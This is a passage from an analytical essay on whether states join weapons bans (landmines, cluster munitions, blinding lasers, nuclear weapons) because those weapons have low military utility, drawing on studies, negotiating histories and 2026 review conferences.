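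Iraq's minefields failed to hold the coalition back. The US 1st Infantry Division had expected to need 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions and did it in two. The ICRC treats this as evidence that mines have little military value. Roy and Friesen put much of the blame on the Iraqi army, which did little to patrol or defend its barriers. They also note the coalition's overwhelming advantages in air power and armoured vehicles. On their account, the war shows that badly defended mines do not stop a much stronger attacker, but mines could still be useful to a competent army facing an equal.

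Their general conclusion, which falls between the two sides, is that anti-personnel mines did not win wars but made movement harder at the lower levels of combat and affected its pace. They also concluded that a combination of other weapons, such as tanks, artillery and machine guns, was "equally, if not more, efficient" and could replace mines.

The Department of Defense rejected GAO's report as flawed, partly because GAO had set out to study the effectiveness of mixed minefields and then narrowed the study to a single war. The department recommended other studies, including one that researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory completed in 2001. *Battlefield Utility of Antipersonnel Landmines and Proposed Alternatives* argues, contrary to the ICRC, that these mines often made a critical difference in battle. The researchers also simulated combat on a computer, using scenarios set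 in Southwest Asia and Northeast Asia.

Part of this disagreement comes from measuring different things, since mines could make a difference in many battles without deciding any of the 26 conflicts that Blagden reviewed. But that does not explain why Livermore and Beach disagree. Beach told Parliament that he knew of no case in which anti-personnel mines had decisively influenced even a skirmish.

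Simulations have the advantage that analysts can run the same battle with and without mines. But analysts also have to specify how the enemy will attack, and Biddle's study suggests that much of the result depends on this choice. Anti-personnel mines will look valuable if the simulated infantry assault on foot, but nearly useless if they stay in their vehicles. Defence planners in Seoul and Brussels could therefore accept most of the findings in these studies and still reach opposite conclusions about the value of mines to their own countries.

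### Who gave up a lot and who gave up little

If low military utility made states more likely to join a ban, states with no hostile land border should have joined early, and states expecting a large ground attack should have held out. Many of the early movers fit this pattern. Belgium outlawed anti-personnel mines in March 1995, and Canada and Switzerland both announced in November that they favoured an immediate international ban. None of the three faced a likely invasion in 1995. Canada's mainland borders only the United States.

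Norway fits less well, because its parliament called for a complete ban in June 1995 even though the country borders Russia. But Norway was in NATO, so it did not depend on its own minefields for defence, and its relations with Russia were fairly good at the time. The Philippines had also given up the mines by early 1996, after decades of internal conflict. A Philippine colonel told the ICRC's 1996 meeting that government troops had managed without them through good intelligence, vigilance and flexible tactics.

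Korea was the hardest case for the treaty's sponsors. North Korea had a very large army close to the border, and Seoul is within about 50 kilometres of the border, so the defenders had little room to retreat. An attack there might well have involved infantry on foot, against whom anti-personnel mines are most useful. Mines had a mixed record in the Korean War. Roy and Friesen write that mines and obstacles worked when troops combined them with rifle, machine-gun and mortar fire, but that mines could not stop massed infantry. The ICRC adds that frequent changes in the tactical situation left many minefields in the wrong place, where they obstructed the troops who had laid them.

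When governments met in Oslo in September 1997 to negotiate the treaty, the United States asked for an exception for Korea. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, this was one of five amendments the United States proposed, and the other participants rejected all of them. The United States then declined to sign. The sponsors had a practical reason to refuse, since other governments also worried about their borders and could have asked for their own exceptions. But keeping the treaty strict meant leaving out a major user and producer of landmines.

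Apart from its concerns about Korea, the United States wanted to keep the anti-personnel mines in its mixed systems, which it could use anywhere. In the mid-1990s the US Army described mines as a "force multiplier" that let it send smaller forces abroad. By 2002, however, presidential policy limited the use of older anti-personnel mines, which do not destroy themselves, to Korea. The Pentagon's research agency also began looking for replacements, particularly for Korea, according to the Potomac Institute, which assisted with the search. That search suggests the government thought the mines had military value there.

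According to its own records, the ICRC gathered military and strategic analysts from across Asia in Manila in July 1997, and most of them signed a declaration calling for a ban. The South Korean and Chinese participants did not sign. They shared the humanitarian concerns but wanted restrictions introduced step by step, according to each country's conditions.

In the mid-1990s, the Finnish and Swedish defence ministries both described anti-personnel mines as an essential protection against invasion. Blagden was unconvinced, since any invader from the east would probably come in armoured vehicles with modern breaching equipment. The Swedish army's commander-in-chief, Åke Sagrén, had said in 1994 that the mines were not vital to national defence. He had also asked the government to withdraw one type because it was as dangerous to Swedish soldiers as to the enemy.

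Sweden ratified the treaty in 1998. Finland, which has a land border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia and was then outside NATO, did not join until 2012. Its government had set that date in 2004 and planned to acquire replacement weapons in the meantime. In the joining rule, this spending would reduce U before Finland gave up the mines. Finland has since left the treaty, but its joining shows that a state can give up a weapon its defence ministry has called essential, at least if it has time and money to replace it and the danger seems distant.

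India's refusal to join the treaty is harder to explain by military utility alone. Several Indian generals were among the sceptics. Dipankar Banerjee, who had commanded a mountain division, told the ICRC that well-trained troops had lost only 1 to 3 per cent of their men when breaching minefields in the wars with Pakistan. India had also decided not to lay anti-personnel mines in peacetime to stop infiltrators along the Pakistani border. Yet neither India nor Pakistan has joined the treaty. Banerjee was giving his personal view, and his government may have rated mines more highly. Or it may have been unwilling to give up even a modestly useful weapon while Pakistan kept its mines, in which case the problem was a low p rather than a high U.

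These cases support the claim that states are more likely to join the landmine ban when mines have low military utility for them. Belgium gave up very little by joining. Finland gave up more and took longer to join, and South Korea and the United States stayed out.

### Whether the campaign changed what mines seemed to be worth

The pattern does not show where governments' views of mines came from. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, argues against the realist view that only militarily useless weapons get banned. Realists explain what states do mainly by power and security. Richard Price made a related argument in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). Both think campaigners changed how governments understood the value of mines. If they are right, the low utility that realists point to was partly a result of the campaign, so it cannot be the independent cause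 of the ban.

Petrova describes how campaigners started from rules that armies already accepted. The law of war requires armies to weigh military advantage against harm to civilians, and campaigners asked whether mines passed that test in practice. She calls this "immanent critique", which means judging an institution by its own standards. It also moved the question out of defence ministries and into public debate. In her course unit for the consortium, she adds that campaigners shifted the burden of proof. Governments that wanted to keep mines had to show that mines were indispensable, which is much harder than showing that they were useful.

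Many armies had little evidence that anti-personnel mines were useful. The ICRC found no sign that professional military organisations had ever systematically studied whether the mines performed as expected in combat. Officers had learned from doctrine that mines were valuable, and almost nobody had asked them to prove it. People can quickly give up an untested belief when someone questions it, so it is plausible that campaigners changed some minds.

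If Petrova and Price are right, political pressure should come before low assessments of mines' military value. Belgium broadly fits this pattern. Its two parliamentary chambers passed the ban in January and March 1995, about a year after military experts unanimously defended mines at the first Geneva meeting and a year before the ICRC published its study. The ICRC describes the same sequence, reporting that "recent political pressure" led Belgium and four other countries to review the mines' military value, and that they then decided the human cost outweighed the limited utility.

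The Canadian government announced its support for a ban on landmines in November 1995, suspended its own use of them in January 1996 and hosted the signing of the treaty in December 1997. In October 1999, after Canada had ratified the treaty, Roy and Friesen were still trying to identify what the army had lost. Their note was the first of three planned reports, and the question of whether the army needed a replacement was left for the later two. They remarked that armed forces are understandably reluctant to give up a useful weapon "on humanitarian grounds alone". Their finding that other weapons were at least as efficient as mines supports the low-utility claim, but it came too late to have informed Canada's decision to support a ban.

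The dates show that the Canadian government committed itself to the ban before its defence department had finished studying the consequences. Ministers did not necessarily ignore military advice, however. Commanders may have told them privately in 1995 that they could do without the mines, and Paul Manson, a former head of the Canadian armed forces, had publicly endorsed the ICRC's conclusions by August 1997.

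In the United States, by contrast, a low assessment of landmines' military value came before a political commitment. The Pentagon had Biddle's sceptical study in June 1994, and in September President Clinton called for the "eventual elimination" of landmines. But the army was not convinced. A briefing paper of August 1995 repeated that anti-personnel mines saved American soldiers' lives. Two years later the government refused to sign the treaty, even though campaigners had a president who shared their aim, the support of retired generals and an expert study they could quote.

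This gives realists a strong reply. Campaigners mostly persuaded governments that had little need of mines. If they could change any government's view of what mines were worth, they should have succeeded in Washington, Moscow, Seoul and Delhi as well as in Ottawa and Brussels. The end of the Cold War had already reduced the threat to most of Europe before the International Campaign to Ban Landmines formed in October 1992, and the consortium's course unit itself lists this as a reason the issue could rise up the agenda. On this view, the campaign made governments notice that their situation had changed.

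Realists can also point to the 1991 Gulf War. American forces took more than 200,000 of their older anti-personnel mines to the Gulf, and commanders had permission to use them whenever they saw a tactical advantage, but there is no confirmed case of any being used. The American forces were mostly attacking, so they had less use for mines than a defending army would, and they did scatter about 28,000 anti-personnel mines of the newer kind. Still, the campaign did not yet exist, so it cannot explain the commanders' reluctance.

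Petrova and Price have a reasonable answer to part of this. Armies had been buying and storing mines for decades, and the United States had millions of them, so a researcher in 1990 who looked at purchases and doctrine would have concluded that armies valued mines highly. Governments examined that belief only under outside pressure. The realist account explains quite well which states joined, but less well why so many joined within a few years of the campaign's start, since a reduced threat alone would not have made them destroy their mines.

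The two accounts can be combined if we separate what mines actually added to a country's defence from what its army believed they added. Mines were probably always of low value to Belgium and Canada, and the campaign brought official opinion closer to their actual value. They were probably more valuable to Korea, where the campaign had much less effect. On this reading, Petrova and Price are right that political pressure can change perceived utility, and realists are right that the pressure works best where mines add little to defence.

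It also makes the low-utility claim harder to use for prediction. Anyone who relied on the experts at the first Geneva meeting in January 1994 would have expected a ban to fail almost everywhere, but 122 governments signed one within four years.

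## Cluster munitions and blinding lasers: bans that spared the useful versions

The drafters of a weapons treaty decide which weapons it bans, so they can change how much a government loses by joining. If they leave a good substitute legal, the loss (U in the joining rule) falls even though the banned weapon is as effective as before. The Mine Ban Treaty, for example, leaves anti-vehicle mines legal. The treaties on cluster munitions and blinding lasers rely more heavily on such exemptions.

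Carve-outs complicate the low-utility claim because the same government may lose a great deal under a broad definition and almost nothing under a narrow one. They also make the claim easy to satisfy, since a ban narrowed until no army objects will succeed without anyone giving up anything. So it matters whether the members of these two treaties gave up anything their armies had wanted to keep.

### The five conditions

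When Norway opened talks in Oslo in February 2007, the participants agreed to prohibit cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm" to civilians, but they still had to settle what counted as acceptable. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) describes the main proposal for sparing some of these weapons. Several governments and manufacturers wanted to exempt bomblets with a self-destruct mechanism, a back-up meant to set off the bomblet if it fails to explode on landing. Others wanted to add a maximum failure rate, such as 1 per cent.

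The convention that governments adopted in Dublin in May 2008 is much stricter. It defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2(2)(c) then exempts a munition that meets all of these conditions:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
3. Each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
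4. Each submunition has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
5. Each submunition has an electronic self-deactivating feature, so that it stops working once an essential part, such as the battery, runs out.

Because the conditions are cumulative, a manufacturer can't make a traditional bomblet legal by giving it a better fuze. The weapons that meet all the conditions are "sensor-fuzed". The German SMArt 155 and the Swedish and French BONUS are artillery shells that each release two submunitions. As a submunition descends, it scans the ground for an armoured vehicle and fires a metal slug through its roof. The American CBU-97 bomb works the same way but carries 40 of these warheads, so it fails the first condition. Germany, Sweden and France have joined the convention, but the United States has not.

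The M85, the bomblet that supporters of the self-destruct exemption usually had in mind, fails all five conditions. A single artillery shell holds 49 of them, and the M85's fuze is mechanical. Bomblets of this type typically weigh about 300 grams and have no sensors. The five conditions therefore exempted a small and expensive class of anti-tank weapon, while the convention banned the cheaper bomblets that armies had bought in large numbers.

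### What armies stood to lose

As with landmines, critics tried to shift the burden of proof. The ICRC (2007) reported that the opening speakers at its expert meeting in Montreux had challenged users to show that cluster munitions had military utility. Norway's foreign ministry paid the country's defence research institute to study whether they did.

Dullum (2008), in *Cluster weapons*, used unclassified data and a computer model of how fragments fly from an exploding warhead. He calculated each weapon's "lethal area", which adds up a soldier's chance of injury at every point around the explosion. One comparison was between the M483A1, an American artillery shell with 88 bomblets, and the M107, an older high-explosive shell of the same calibre. The M107 lethal areas below assume a proximity fuze, which sets the shell off above the ground.

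| Measure | Cluster shell (M483A1) | High-explosive shell (M107) |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal area against standing soldiers | 1,038 m² | 1,154 m² |
| Lethal area against soldiers lying down | 2,203 m² | 884 m² |
| Area in which fire suppresses the enemy | 1.4 hectares | 3.2 hectares |
| Shells needed to disable one infantry fighting vehicle | 50–70 | 150–200 |

The bomblets do badly against standing soldiers because they explode on the ground and throw most of their fragments sideways or downwards, so they mainly hit legs. The M85's manufacturer claimed a lethal area of 197 square metres per bomblet against standing troops, but Dullum calculated 16. When his institute set one off between metal plates to check the model, the bomblet produced about 30 per cent fewer fragments than expected.

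Dullum concluded that cluster shells were at most 50 per cent more effective than the M107 against people, and that modern high-explosive shells, which their makers claim are 30 per cent better than the M107, nearly close the gap. But his own figures for soldiers lying down show the cluster shell to be about two and a half times as effective as the M107, and so nearly twice as effective as a shell 30 per cent better. This case matters because soldiers under artillery fire lie down if they can. Rough ground and vegetation make the bomblets much less effective, however, and a plain shell with a proximity fuze may do better against men in trenches.

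Dullum found that sensor-fuzed weapons were so much more effective than cluster munitions against armoured vehicles that they were worth their high price. He found no task for which cluster munitions were the best choice. An army without them might need more time and resources for an operation, but would not lose a unique capability.

His finding depended on the ban not covering sensor-fuzed weapons. He wrote that they would be the only effective way to destroy armoured vehicles at long range once traditional cluster munitions were gone. He presented his conclusions to a conference in Wellington in February 2008, three months before governments agreed on the carve-out in Dublin. The best-known evidence that cluster munitions had low utility therefore rested on a definition that the negotiators had not yet adopted. Under a ban that also covered SMArt and BONUS, the same analysis would have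 shown a serious loss.

Even with the carve-out, armies that could not afford sensor-fuzed shells or guided rockets stood to lose more than those that could. Dullum also observed that large infantry formations, the weapon's original target, were rare in counterinsurgency, the kind of war most Western armies were fighting in 2008. Russia and Ukraine never joined the convention and have since used cluster munitions against each other.

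The Pentagon disagreed with Dullum's conclusion. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* quotes the Pentagon's view that cluster munitions have "clear military utility" and reduce the risk to American troops. The Pentagon also argued that they can do less damage to civilians than one large bomb, for instance against a military target on the roof of an occupied building. Neither side was neutral, since Norway was leading the effort to ban the weapon and the United States was defending its own stocks. Dullum did accept that cluster munitions were adequate for nearly every task, which is convenient for an army that can't be sure what it will face.

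### The M85 in Lebanon

The case for exempting self-destruct bomblets depended on their reliability. Several manufacturers and governments said tests showed failure rates below 1 or 2 per cent, and most references put the M85's rate below 1 per cent. King and colleagues checked this against what deminers found in southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired M85s in 2006. At the three sites with enough data for a firm conclusion, 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent of the bomblets had failed to explode. The true rates may have been higher, because the researchers left out containers that had not opened properly.

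Shells with 49 bomblets each leave about one dud for every two shells fired if 1 per cent of the bomblets fail, and about five duds per shell if 10 per cent fail.

The tests were misleading partly because testers fired onto hard ground, where the impact fuze nearly always works, so the self-destruct mechanism was rarely needed. In combat, many bomblets were damaged before they landed. The shell's spin broke components in some, and others collided or were hit by fragments from a neighbour's explosion. If the damage stops a bomblet from arming, neither the impact fuze nor the self-destruct mechanism can set it off. Using a larger propelling charge to fire further also made the shell spin faster, which produced more duds.

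The M85 did fail less often than American bomblets with no self-destruct mechanism, but King and colleagues could not tell whether the mechanism was the reason. Norway's foreign ministry also paid for this study, and one of the three authors worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity that published it. But Norway owned M85s and had suspended their use, so its government was also paying for evidence against one of its own weapons.

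These results tell us more about the harm the M85 does than about its military utility, since a bomblet that fails one time in ten still usually works. In the joining rule, they mainly raise B, the humanitarian and reputational benefit of joining. They also made the self-destruct exemption much harder to defend. A treaty with a 1 per cent limit would have needed a way to check failure rates, and the study found that ordinary testing could not predict them.

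### Britain's change of position

Britain had wanted to keep the M85, which the convention eventually banned. Its forces fired M85s in southern Iraq in 2003. In March 2007 it withdrew its older cluster munitions but kept the M85 and a helicopter rocket carrying nine bomblets. King and colleagues cite a British draft treaty text as an example of the proposals to exempt self-destruct bomblets. *Out of Balance*, by the British campaign group Article 36, accuses officials of repeating manufacturers' failure rates while ignoring field data they already had.

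On 28 May 2008, two days before the Dublin conference adopted the convention, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would support a ban on all cluster munitions, including those still in service. Since March 2007, the evidence from Lebanon had changed, and holding out had become more politically damaging because most of Britain's European allies were about to accept the text. British forces had acquired no new substitute in that time, so this looks like a case where B rose until it exceeded U.

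Britain is only a partial counterexample to the low-utility claim. Its army had other artillery and could buy guided weapons, it faced no likely invasion, and officials may have overstated the M85's value as a negotiating tactic. But the government gave up a weapon it had used in war only five years earlier and had tried to exempt from the treaty. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments only ban weapons their armies no longer want.

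Article 21 of the convention also made joining easier for Britain and other American allies. It lets a member's forces take part in operations with a non-member that might use cluster munitions. The member's forces still may not use the weapon themselves, or expressly request its use when they alone control the choice of munitions. Members must also try to discourage non-members from using it. The Mine Ban Treaty has no equivalent clause.

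Without Article 21, an ally might have had to choose between joining the convention and fighting alongside the United States. The clause also affects U, because Britain keeps some of the weapon's benefit after destroying its own stock if American guns can still fire cluster munitions in a battle that British troops are fighting. A country that expects to fight alone gets no such benefit.

### What the laser protocol leaves legal

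Protocol IV exempts more of what armies wanted. It bans lasers designed to permanently blind the naked eye, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's purposes. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision must be 20 feet away to see what most people can see from 200 feet.

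The protocol still allows rangefinders, which measure the distance to a target, and designators, which guide bombs and missiles onto it, even though many of them can damage eyes. It also allows dazzlers, which temporarily overwhelm a person's sight. Armies must take "all feasible precautions" against permanently blinding people, but the ban does not cover blindness caused incidentally by a legitimate use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment.

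The exemption for optical equipment is the most controversial. Binoculars and gunsights concentrate a laser beam, so a laser aimed at a soldier's sights may destroy his eyes before it damages the sights. According to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995), the Red Cross had proposed a single sentence prohibiting blinding as a method of warfare, and a draft from January 1995 kept that principle. The United States, with British support, insisted on exempting incidental injuries and attacks on optics, arguing that soldiers who blinded someone by accident might otherwise face war crimes charges. Germany replied that without a precise ban, soldiers were more likely to be blinded than to be charged with blinding someone, but the exemption stayed.

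The line between dazzling and blinding is also uncertain. McCall (1997), in *Blinded by the Light*, quotes two laser experts who thought it almost impossible to dazzle someone in daylight without permanently damaging the eye. A laser that dazzles near the limit of its range can blind at shorter distances. So an army that keeps dazzlers also keeps some ability to blind, although it cannot lawfully buy a laser designed to do so.

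### The American programmes

The United States had begun developing laser weapons in the mid-1970s. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, reports estimates that it had spent more than $400 million on research and testing by 1995 without fully fielding a single system. In May of that year, Human Rights Watch publicized ten American programmes, and McCall counts about sixteen types of tactical laser under development. These were the main ones:

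| Programme | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stingray | Mounted on an armoured vehicle | Sent to the 1991 Gulf War but not used as a weapon |
| Outrider | Vehicle-mounted successor to Stingray | Reached the prototype stage |
| Dazer | Hand-held, about 9 kg | Sent to the Gulf War but not used |
| Cobra | Portable | Reached the prototype stage |
| Saber 203 | Fired from a grenade launcher, intended to dazzle | Sent to Somalia in 1995, where the commander forbade dazzling |
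| Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS) | Mounted on a rifle | Production contract awarded in August 1995, cancelled in October |

The LCMS was the most advanced. Its stated purpose was to find and disable enemy optical and electro-optical devices, but it could also burn a person's retina from about 900 metres away. The Army planned to buy around 2,500 of them.

The American government defended blinding lasers for years. Army lawyers concluded in 1988 that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser did not cause "unnecessary suffering", which the laws of war forbid. In January 1995 an American delegate told the other CCW members that a protocol was inadvisable because it would interfere with legitimate lasers. The following month, President Clinton wrote to members of Congress that negotiations on lasers would divert attention from landmines.

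The US position changed within weeks that autumn. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress had asked Defense Secretary William Perry to prohibit deliberate blinding. On 31 August the Army awarded the first production contract for the LCMS, and the next day the Pentagon announced that it would prohibit lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Perry's deputy ordered an end to the LCMS programme on 5 October, while diplomats in Vienna were finishing the protocol.

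China's plans may have influenced this decision. Earlier in 1995 the Chinese company Norinco had begun marketing the ZM-87, a 34-kilogram laser on a tripod, and had stated openly in its sales literature that the weapon could injure eyes. McCall thinks this was possibly the biggest spur to the international ban. China nevertheless accepted the protocol and praised it as the first ban on an inhumane weapon before the weapon had been used.

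### Was the blinding laser useful?

A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva treats the protocol as a ban on a weapon with "considerable military utility" in which many countries had invested. If that is right, the protocol is a counterexample to the low-utility claim. The post gives no evidence of the weapon's utility, but some exists. Army studies from the early 1980s called tactical lasers "highly effective force multipliers". By 1992 the Army, the Marine Corps and the Special Operations Command had all drawn up requirements for small laser weapons. The plan to buy 2,500 LCMS units also predates the change in policy, so it was not made to fit the ban.

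On the opposite reading, governments gave up something of marginal value and kept a legal substitute. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said in September 1995 that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. Peters adds that Perry had found little support for it among senior officers. A laser needs a direct line of sight, smoke and dust weaken the beam, and the operator may not be able to tell whether it has hit anyone. The Army was about to produce the LCMS but had not yet worked out tactics for using it. Even Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which presents the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons, concedes that blinding lasers would not have been a "groundbreaking" addition to warfare.

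Lodal was defending a decision the Pentagon had already made, so his statement is weaker evidence than the Army's earlier plans. Peters consulted for Human Rights Watch and represented it at the conference, and her arguments about the weapon's limitations served the campaign for a ban. The negotiating record is more useful because it shows what governments insisted on keeping.

According to Human Rights Watch, the United States said it would join the emerging consensus if it did not have to restrict lasers designed for targeting, range-finding or countering optical and electro-optical devices. Japan wanted to protect lasers used for guidance and measurement. Sweden, which had first proposed a ban in 1973, assured other governments that it did not want to deny anyone military laser technology, since no modern army, including its own, would accept that. No major power defended the right to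 blind people who were looking with the naked eye.

This makes the two readings easier to reconcile. Most of the evidence for high utility concerns lasers that attack sights and sensors, which the protocol left legal, while the evidence for low utility mainly concerns blinding as an end in itself, which it banned. The *Duck of Minerva* post is therefore right that armies valued laser weapons, but it does not show that they gave up the uses they valued. Several readers made a similar objection in the comments, and one claimed that the Pentagon had drafted the text. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but Arkin's account confirms that American negotiators shaped the most important exemption.

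The LCMS does not quite fit this explanation. Its official purpose was to disable optical equipment, so the Pentagon could have argued that the protocol allowed it, but cancelled it anyway. McCall attributes the decision partly to cost and partly to diplomatic, political and humanitarian concerns. In November 1995 the Army argued in a legal memorandum for a looser interpretation of the ban, under which the negotiators had meant to forbid only mass blinding and armies could still blind individual soldiers. Perry rejected that interpretation the following May.

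Reciprocity may also have helped. Experts at a Red Cross meeting in 1991 predicted that rich countries would have these weapons to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. The Red Cross later warned that mass-produced blinding lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. American soldiers relied heavily on binoculars, gunsights and laser designators, and the Marine Corps warned that anyone using these devices towards the enemy now risked permanent blindness. In the joining rule, A was large for the United States because its troops would benefit if rivals held back. C was close to zero because the protocol required neither inspections nor the destruction of stocks. But without inspections, the United States had little way of knowing whether its rivals were complying, which weakens reciprocity as an explanation.

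### Lasers that burn

The protocol does not ban lasers that burn people. A guest post on Just Security calls this an anomaly, because an army may kill a soldier with a laser, subject to the general laws of war, but may not use one designed to blind him. The post argues that the law should regulate the effects of weapons instead of banning particular technologies, since a ban can force armies to use deadlier legal methods.

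American delegates made a similar argument in 1995, and Peters has a good reply. Conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and many of the wounded recover, so the alternative to being blinded is often a wound that heals. Blindness from a laser is usually permanent. This does not justify burning someone to death with a laser, but it is a reason to ban blinding weapons even if death is worse than blindness.

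The reply is weaker when the choice is between a laser that blinds and a laser that kills. The protocol probably bans only the first partly because militaries wanted the second. By the mid-1990s the United States was developing powerful lasers to destroy missiles in flight, and a treaty covering every laser capable of burning a person could have threatened those programmes. The American government accepted a ban on blinding only after it was sure its other lasers would stay legal.

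## Nuclear weapons: a ban that no possessor has joined

The treaties on lasers and cluster munitions left armies the versions they most wanted, but the nuclear ban covers every nuclear weapon. It also forbids members to host another country's nuclear weapons or to encourage anyone to do what the treaty bans, and its supporters generally take this to rule out relying on an ally's weapons. Joining would therefore require possessors to give up all their nuclear weapons and, on this reading, require their allies to give up the protection they believe those weapons provide.

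### The possessors' reasons

Governments adopted the TPNW on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining, according to ASIL's *United Nations Conference Adopts Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). The possessors and some of their allies had boycotted the talks, as JURIST's *UN adopts historic nuclear disarmament treaty* (2017) reported. The United States, Britain and France announced the same day that they did not intend ever to join. Their main reason, as quoted by the online archive Connexions, was that the treaty is "incompatible with the policy of nuclear deterrence". Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect retaliation whose harm would outweigh any gain. The three governments credited it with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years.

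China and Russia joined them in October 2018. In the UK government's *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, all five states complained that the ban ignores the security conditions states face and "will not result in the elimination of a single weapon". In January 2022, the five leaders affirmed in *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members* (Biden, 2022) that nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war".

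Possessors also say their weapons protect their allies, an arrangement often called a nuclear umbrella. In a joint statement reported by NEWS.am, Presidents Biden and Macron described deterrence as essential to both countries' security and central to NATO's defence. In March 2026, Britain repeated that its weapons remain committed to defending its NATO allies (UK government, *Statement by the United Kingdom on UK-France nuclear policy and cooperation*, 2026). The allies appear to value this protection. In its statement for that spring's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Germany argued that it must concentrate on strengthening deterrence and defence within NATO and the EU (reprinted in part by the anti-nuclear lawyers' group IALANA, 2026).

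None of these statements mentions status, but governments would be unlikely to admit that they keep nuclear weapons for prestige. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 1996 that prestige and domestic politics explain some nuclear programmes better than security does. The UN Charter created the five permanent seats on the Security Council in 1945, when only the United States had the bomb, so having it was not a condition for a seat, even though the five states that now hold those seats are the same five in the 2018 statement.

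Nuclear deterrence has no obvious permitted substitute. A large conventional army can inflict heavy losses on an invader, but an attacker may still hope to win quickly. Nuclear retaliation can destroy the attacker's cities within an hour, even if the defender is losing the war. This matters most to a state that cannot match its enemy's conventional forces, as Pakistan cannot match India's. Britain and France could rely on American protection instead, but they would then be depending on American nuclear weapons. So if the possessors are right about deterrence, U in the joining rule is very large for them.

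### What the members gave up

Most of the TPNW's 75 parties had given up the option of building nuclear weapons decades earlier, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The NPT recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a weapon before 1967, and commits them to pursue disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire the weapons. The NPT has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). A country such as Ireland therefore gave up almost nothing more by joining the TPNW.

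| What the state had | Parties to the TPNW | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of its own, later destroyed | South Africa | None |
| Soviet weapons on its territory after 1991 | Kazakhstan | Belarus, Ukraine |
| A past weapons programme, never completed | None of any size | Argentina, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland and others |
| An ally's open nuclear guarantee | None | NATO's 29 members without their own weapons, Japan, South Korea, Australia |

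Indonesia comes closest to filling the gap in the third row. Its officials announced in 1965 that it would build a bomb, but it had little more than a small research reactor. Brazil and Libya had programmes and signed the TPNW, but neither had ratified it by 2025. The fourth row depends on the word "open". The Philippines is a party and has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, and Kazakhstan belongs to a Russian-led alliance, but neither bases its defence policy on its ally's nuclear weapons. MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) names three EU members as parties, Austria, Ireland and Malta, and all three are outside NATO.

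Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attack in war, shows how much the American guarantee matters. On 3 December 2026 the General Assembly adopted Japan's nuclear abolition resolution for the 33rd year running, with 148 states in favour, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. That same week Japan declined even to observe the TPNW's conference. It supports abolition but is not willing to give up American protection before abolition happens.

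The low-utility claim predicts this pattern, which is clearer than the one for landmines. But the table leaves out a large group. Subtracting the parties, the nine possessors and their openly protected allies from the world's 197 states leaves roughly 80 that have not joined, including the 26 signatories that have not ratified. These states would lose very little by joining, so low utility does not seem to be enough to make a state join. Some may have slow parliaments, and others may not want to annoy a possessor that gives them aid or trade.

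### Two conferences in 2026

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text to a decision because he saw there was no consensus. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the association's reporters that the United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran refused it and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. At the previous two conferences, Russia had objected to wording about a Ukrainian power plant in 2022, and the United States had blocked a proposed conference on the Middle East in 2015.

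These disputes were mostly about particular conflicts, so the failures are weak evidence about what nuclear weapons are worth to their owners. The earlier cuts to the draft are better evidence. According to the United Nations account, the passages removed by the fourth version included criticism of states that expand or modernize their arsenals, a reference to promises not to use nuclear weapons first, concerns about nuclear guarantees to allies, and a statement that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep the weapons indefinitely. The account doesn't identify who asked for each cut, but probably only possessors and the allies they protect would have wanted these.

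The TPNW's first Review Conference took place in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with the South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo presiding. No possessor attended. The conference was meant to review the treaty's first five years in force and agree on a plan for the next five, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that members called for more states to join, help for victims of nuclear tests and a system for verifying disarmament.

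Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters at the opening that nuclear weapons were becoming more prominent in security doctrines, according to Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026). After the NPT conference, she had also warned the nuclear-weapon states that if they did not disarm, other states might not keep their promises. That warning concerns p in the joining rule. Some governments gave up the bomb partly because they expected the possessors to reduce and eventually eliminate their own arsenals, and they may regret the deal if that never happens.

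### Other reasons to stay out

Nuclear weapons differ from landmines in several ways besides their utility, and any of these differences might explain why no possessor has joined.

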